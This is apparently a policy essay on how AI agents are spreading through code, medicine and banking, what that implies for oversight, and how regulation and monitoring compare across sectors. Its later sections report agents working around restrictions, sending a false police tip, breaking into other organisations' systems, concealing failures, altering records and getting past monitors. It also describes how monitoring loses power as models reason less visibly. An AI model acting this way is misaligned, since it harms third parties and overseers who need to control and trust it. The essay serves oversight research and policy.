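The need to reorganise work does better as a separate explanation, because the cost and visibility of errors don't explain why a company would abandon a tool that works. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, found that the most valuable uses often involved redesigning jobs around AI. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026) reports that some of the companies built automation that worked and then shelved it because staff objected, the work fell unevenly on people or the company had not made the other changes it needed. A law firm, for example, went back to its old process. All of the companies were already customers, though, so the interviews can't show what stops other firms from starting.

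The tool also affects how much people delegate. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the ordinary chat product, while a typical Claude Code session that did so took one prompt. A bad blog post does the same harm in either case. People who choose Claude Code may already prefer to delegate, but two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from users delegating more on the same kinds of task.

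The features therefore seem better at predicting which tasks an organisation will refuse to hand over, while the rival explanations better predict how long it will take to hand over the rest.

### Slow or fast?

In their Knight essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work even if models improve quickly. They argue that developers discover many failures only by using a system in real conditions, so they have to widen its use in steps and wait for the results of each. A lot of history supports this view. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later it serves the public in 14 American cities. Clinics barely use the autonomous eye test that the FDA authorised in 2018. Europe's aviation regulator thinks fully automated airliners are unlikely until after 2050, according to MIT Sloan Management Review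 Middle East.

Rapid progress in AI could even make the evidence problem worse. If a company replaces its model every few months, a two-year study of the cancers the model misses will describe a version that is no longer in use.

The case that agents will spread faster starts from the gap between what they can do and what people let them do, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff doubled their success rate with Claude Code on their hardest tasks, and the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees were also closing more sales and processing more contracts, so the gains extended beyond code.

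Change may also come suddenly. In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, an organisation that minimises cost moves a whole task to AI as soon as AI becomes even slightly cheaper than a person after allowing for risk. People could therefore keep a task for ten years and then lose it within a year, which would make the slow history of high-stakes work a poor guide to its future. Real organisations have switching costs and nervous managers, so the change would be more gradual than in the model, but Waymo's tenfold growth in 22 months looks somewhat like the sudden shift it predicts.

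Anthropic also provides some of the best evidence that the time people have to supervise agents still limits their use. Even its non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. About 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Few companies are keener to use agents than Anthropic, so others will probably meet the same limit. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, which suggests that they will approve fewer steps themselves.

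The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent's errors can be measured before their consequences appear. This is sometimes possible for reading tasks. A screening programme that kept its mammograms from 2020 already knows which women later developed cancer, so it can test a new model on those images within days. This removes most of the wait, although tests on stored images can make software look better than it is.

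Old records are much less useful for testing actions, because they show only what happened after a person's decision. If a doctor stopped a drug, nobody can look up what would have happened to that patient if software had renewed it. The fast forecast therefore looks right for code and a lot of office work, and it could be right for reading images. The slow forecast looks right for treatment, long loans and other work where the action changes the outcome and the outcome takes years to appear.

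### Predictions for four kinds of work

By the end of 2027, a published study of a company with at least 500 developers will report that more than half of its merged code changes had no human reviewer (75% confidence). At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests without a human reviewer rose from 11% to 32% in a little over a year, and the same pace would take it past half during 2027. Errors in code show up quickly, and most are easy to undo before release. The prediction is most likely to fail because an expensive incident brings reviewers back or because no company is willing to publish the figure.

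**Clinical notes.** By January 2028, at least 45% of the doctors Doximity surveys will use an AI scribe (70% confidence). Use has been growing by about one percentage point a month. At that rate it would reach about 53% by then, but the remaining doctors are probably less enthusiastic than the early adopters. No large American health system will have dropped the requirement that a clinician sign each note by that date (95% confidence). A signature costs the hospital very little and keeps the doctor responsible for errors, so health systems have almost nothing to gain by removing it.

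By the end of 2028, at least one national or regional screening programme in Europe will routinely let software report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them (60% confidence). Programmes that read every exam twice are short of radiologists and could save a great deal of work. They can test the software on old exams and return to full reading if something goes wrong. Based on the features alone, the figure would be lower, because a missed cancer is dangerous and slow to appear, and some national guidelines still forbid the practice. The FDA is less likely to authorise such software by then (20% confidence), partly because it doubts that radiologists catch the errors of tools that only assist them.

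By the end of 2027, at least one of JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America will let another company's AI agent prepare payments to other people or companies for the customer to approve (60% confidence). A customer can check the name and amount in seconds, and Bank of America already wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The main obstacle is the banks' fear of losing deposits. It is very unlikely (7%) that any of the three will let these agents send such payments without approval by then, because instant payments are hard to recover and nobody has settled who pays when an agent sends one by mistake. If a bank allowed this before the question was settled, liability would matter less than the table suggests.

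## What does the pattern imply for oversight?

Companies have mostly used agents for work whose errors they can see and correct. Deployment could therefore largely limit itself, because a company that can't check an agent's work won't rely on it. A more pessimistic view is that agents will become cheap before anyone can check their work, and companies will deploy them anyway.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, spread because people could judge the output in seconds. Longer tasks are much harder to check, but competition still pushes companies to automate them. If this is right, companies' caution so far is weak evidence that they will stay cautious over the next few years.

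### Does deployment limit itself?

The big banks' refusal to let outside agents move money fits the optimistic view. The caution of hospitals and robotaxi companies is weaker evidence for that view, because regulators, licensing laws and insurers restrict medicine and driving, so it doesn't show what companies would do if left alone.

Work that needs no outside permission is a better test. The company that He and colleagues studied let far more code through without human review, and Californian doctors left some AI-drafted notes unedited. Both cases give some support to the pessimistic view, but neither is conclusive, because most of the unreviewed code and unedited notes may have been sound.

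A company could find out which view fits its own code by sorting the unreviewed changes into those that a test can check, such as a fix for a delivery charge, and those whose faults take years to appear, such as a database design. The optimistic view fits if people have stopped reviewing only the first kind, and the pessimistic view fits if they have stopped reviewing both kinds at the same rate.

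If the optimistic view is right, we should also see companies spend more on checking as agents do more, and withdraw agents after failures that no outsider has heard about. If the pessimistic view is right, we should see companies find errors later and later, often because somebody outside complains. The answer probably depends on who is harmed, since a company has less reason to limit an agent whose mistakes harm outsiders.

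### Do regulators notice hidden errors?

Regulators would therefore be most useful where errors are slow to appear or harm outsiders. But they may focus on errors that everyone can see. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways two days after three of its cars entered a construction closure. The mammography software of the 1990s led to needless biopsies. Researchers published the evidence in 2007, but Medicare kept paying extra for the software until 2018.

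Some regulators do look for hidden errors. The FDA refused to exempt radiology software from review partly because a doctor often can't recognise a false flag, and banks have to validate loan models whose mistakes take years to show. But in these cases an authority already had the power to ask for evidence. Legislators have often created such powers after a visible disaster. The US Congress tightened drug testing in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and extended the FDA's control over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women.

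So visible harm tends to lead governments to create regulators, which can then look for less visible harm. For AI agents that do general office work, this process is just beginning. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several publicised incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems also followed a public disclosure.

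### Duties for cars, devices and agents

American law asks far more of companies that make cars and medical devices than of companies that make general-purpose agents.

| Duty | Driverless cars | Medical devices | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get permission first | In California and some other states | Yes, for most AI devices | No |
| Report harm | Serious crashes within five days, many lesser ones monthly | Deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days | "Critical safety incidents" only, under state laws |
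| Correct faults | Report a safety defect within five working days and fix it free | Report corrections that reduce a health risk | No specific duty |
| Stop when told | California can suspend a permit; NHTSA can order a recall | The FDA can order a recall | State AI laws rely on fines and lawsuits |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent could therefore file false reports with a dozen police forces without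 its developer having to report the incident under SB 53, whereas a robotaxi operator has to report a crash that does a few thousand dollars of damage.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws cover the companies that develop models, but not a shop or law firm that gives an agent access to its email.

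The EU's AI Act requires systems for "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring a person's credit, to allow effective human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. They object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. That seems right, given how poorly people check machines in experiments. A company could formally satisfy the rule by appointing someone who approves everything.

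The duty also does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will then cover a general-purpose agent that an employer uses to rank job applicants, but not the same agent when it writes marketing emails.

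Europe has gone further with the developers of the most capable general models, who have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model, which comes closest to a recall power for agents. But serious incidents are events such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so most slow and scattered errors would not have to be reported here either.

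### What agents did in 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a restriction, evaded limits on its web tool and exploited a basic software flaw. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

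On 18 July, a Claude model that was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They had not noticed the error for 81 days, although it left a complete written record.

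More serious cases took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

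These incidents show that agents' errors can stay hidden for months even from a company with complete records and a strong interest in finding them. They are less useful for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. All four intrusions occurred in security tests without the usual safeguards. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

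### Which safeguards carry over?

Medicine and driving have developed six safeguards that regulators might apply to AI agents. Each was designed for a system that performs a narrow task and does not tend to hide its mistakes.

**A stated operating domain.** Companies can easily list the websites an agent may visit, the files it may change and the most it may spend. Enforcing these limits is harder than keeping a robotaxi inside its mapped area because an agent, unlike a Waymo car, might look for a gap in its limits in order to finish a task, as the October cases show. An agent may also misjudge where it is. In the four intrusions, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, according to Anthropic. The limits therefore need to be enforced by software that the agent can't change, such as a payment account with a fixed balance, rather than by instructions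 in its prompt, which are much weaker.

An agent can act in many different ways even within tight limits. Software that tests for diabetic eye disease has only a few possible results, while an agent that can choose among 30 actions at each of ten steps has about 590 trillion possible sequences. Most would be pointless, but there are still too many sensible ones to test in advance. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most companies that use agents can afford.

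Doctronic's plan to review every renewal at first, then only a sample, depends on the renewals being much alike. Success at booking flights is little evidence that an agent will handle a tax return well. But a company can expand an agent's autonomy one type of action at a time. It might let the agent read invoices for a month, then prepare payments for approval, and finally pay known suppliers up to $500 without approval.

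Frequent model updates make this time-consuming. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 supervised payments without a mistake to show that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. At 100 payments a day, that would take 30 working days. If the supplier replaced the model every quarter and the company restarted the test each time, the agent would spend nearly half its life under full supervision. Companies will be tempted to assume that the new model is at least as good as the old one, which is often true on average but sometimes false for a particular task.

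**Constant monitoring.** Vara monitors by counting, so a site that suddenly clears more mammograms stands out. Companies can also count an agent's refunds or failed payments. Counting won't reveal a single harmful action in an unusual task, so developers also have AI models read what agents do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

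There are too many records for people to read themselves. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used Claude, which may overlook the same mistakes it makes.

An agent's written reasoning is especially useful to a monitor because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts, but this evidence is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems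 without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In tests that told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue. Models that are better at predicting text also tend to reason better without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI notes that both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. Still, the results suggest that the usual ways of making models more capable also make their written reasoning less informative. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Winter argues that developers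 should not accept less informative reasoning in exchange for more capable models.

Agents may also misreport their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their accounts of what they did, and Anthropic has collected case studies of agents that altered records or hid a code change. A program that reads mammograms may miss a tumour, but it won't alter the patient's file afterwards. Companies using agents therefore need records that the agent can't write to, such as the bank's own list of payments. These records will reveal most errors in routine work, because a wrong payment appears in the account whatever the agent's reasoning was. Losing the written reasoning matters more for long, unusual tasks, where each action can look harmless on its own.

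Companies can go back to working without an AI agent only if they keep enough trained staff to do its work or can let the work wait. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic quickly cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. That was easy because no customer depended on the access. Vara's sites can return to full reading because their radiologists still work there. Klarna would need to find hundreds of people if a fault forced it to switch off its customer service assistant. If many companies used the same model, they would all need to find staff at the same time.

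**Incident reports** carry over easily, because a company can describe what an agent did as readily as a carmaker can describe a crash. Regulators would need a broader definition of an incident than the state laws use. They could require a report whenever an agent acts on another organisation's system without permission, even if it does no damage. That definition would have covered the false tip. But California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a short deadline wouldn't have helped with the January intrusion, which nobody discovered for seven months.

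Reports also need a total to compare them with. NHTSA can divide crashes by miles, but many companies don't know how many agents they have. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff at most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors knowing. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person who can revoke its authority. A register would make it easier to report incidents and shut agents down, although staff who use agents without approval might not register them either.

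The January incident is a small piece of evidence for independent audits, since Anthropic found it while preparing records for outsiders. Anthropic said METR's review would run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend it. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require can check whether a developer keeps complete records and investigates what it finds. It is less useful for judging a particular model, because the developer may have replaced that model before the auditor finishes. It also can't show whether a customer has given a model too much access.

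### Does oversight delay safer machines?

The main objection to more oversight is that it can delay systems that are safer than people. In driving, the harm from delay is large enough to estimate. Waymo's own safety figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. Suppose a nine-month wait for a permit prevents 200,000 miles of driverless travel a week, and people drive those miles instead. The delay would cause about 24 extra injury crashes. Regulators would be wrong to ignore these injuries because nobody will blame them for the delay.

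The objection is much weaker for most agents, because nobody has measured whether they are safer than the people they would replace. A review of 250 patients is too small to show whether Doctronic's system renews prescriptions more carefully than a tired doctor. Companies often get such measurements through oversight, as Waymo did by recording every mile.

The delay also depends on the safeguard. Having a person approve every action adds the most delay, and in experiments people often approve dangerous actions anyway. Keeping a record that the agent can't alter, and using it to report incidents, adds almost none. Regulators who worry about holding back useful agents could start with records and reports, and require advance approval only for irreversible actions.
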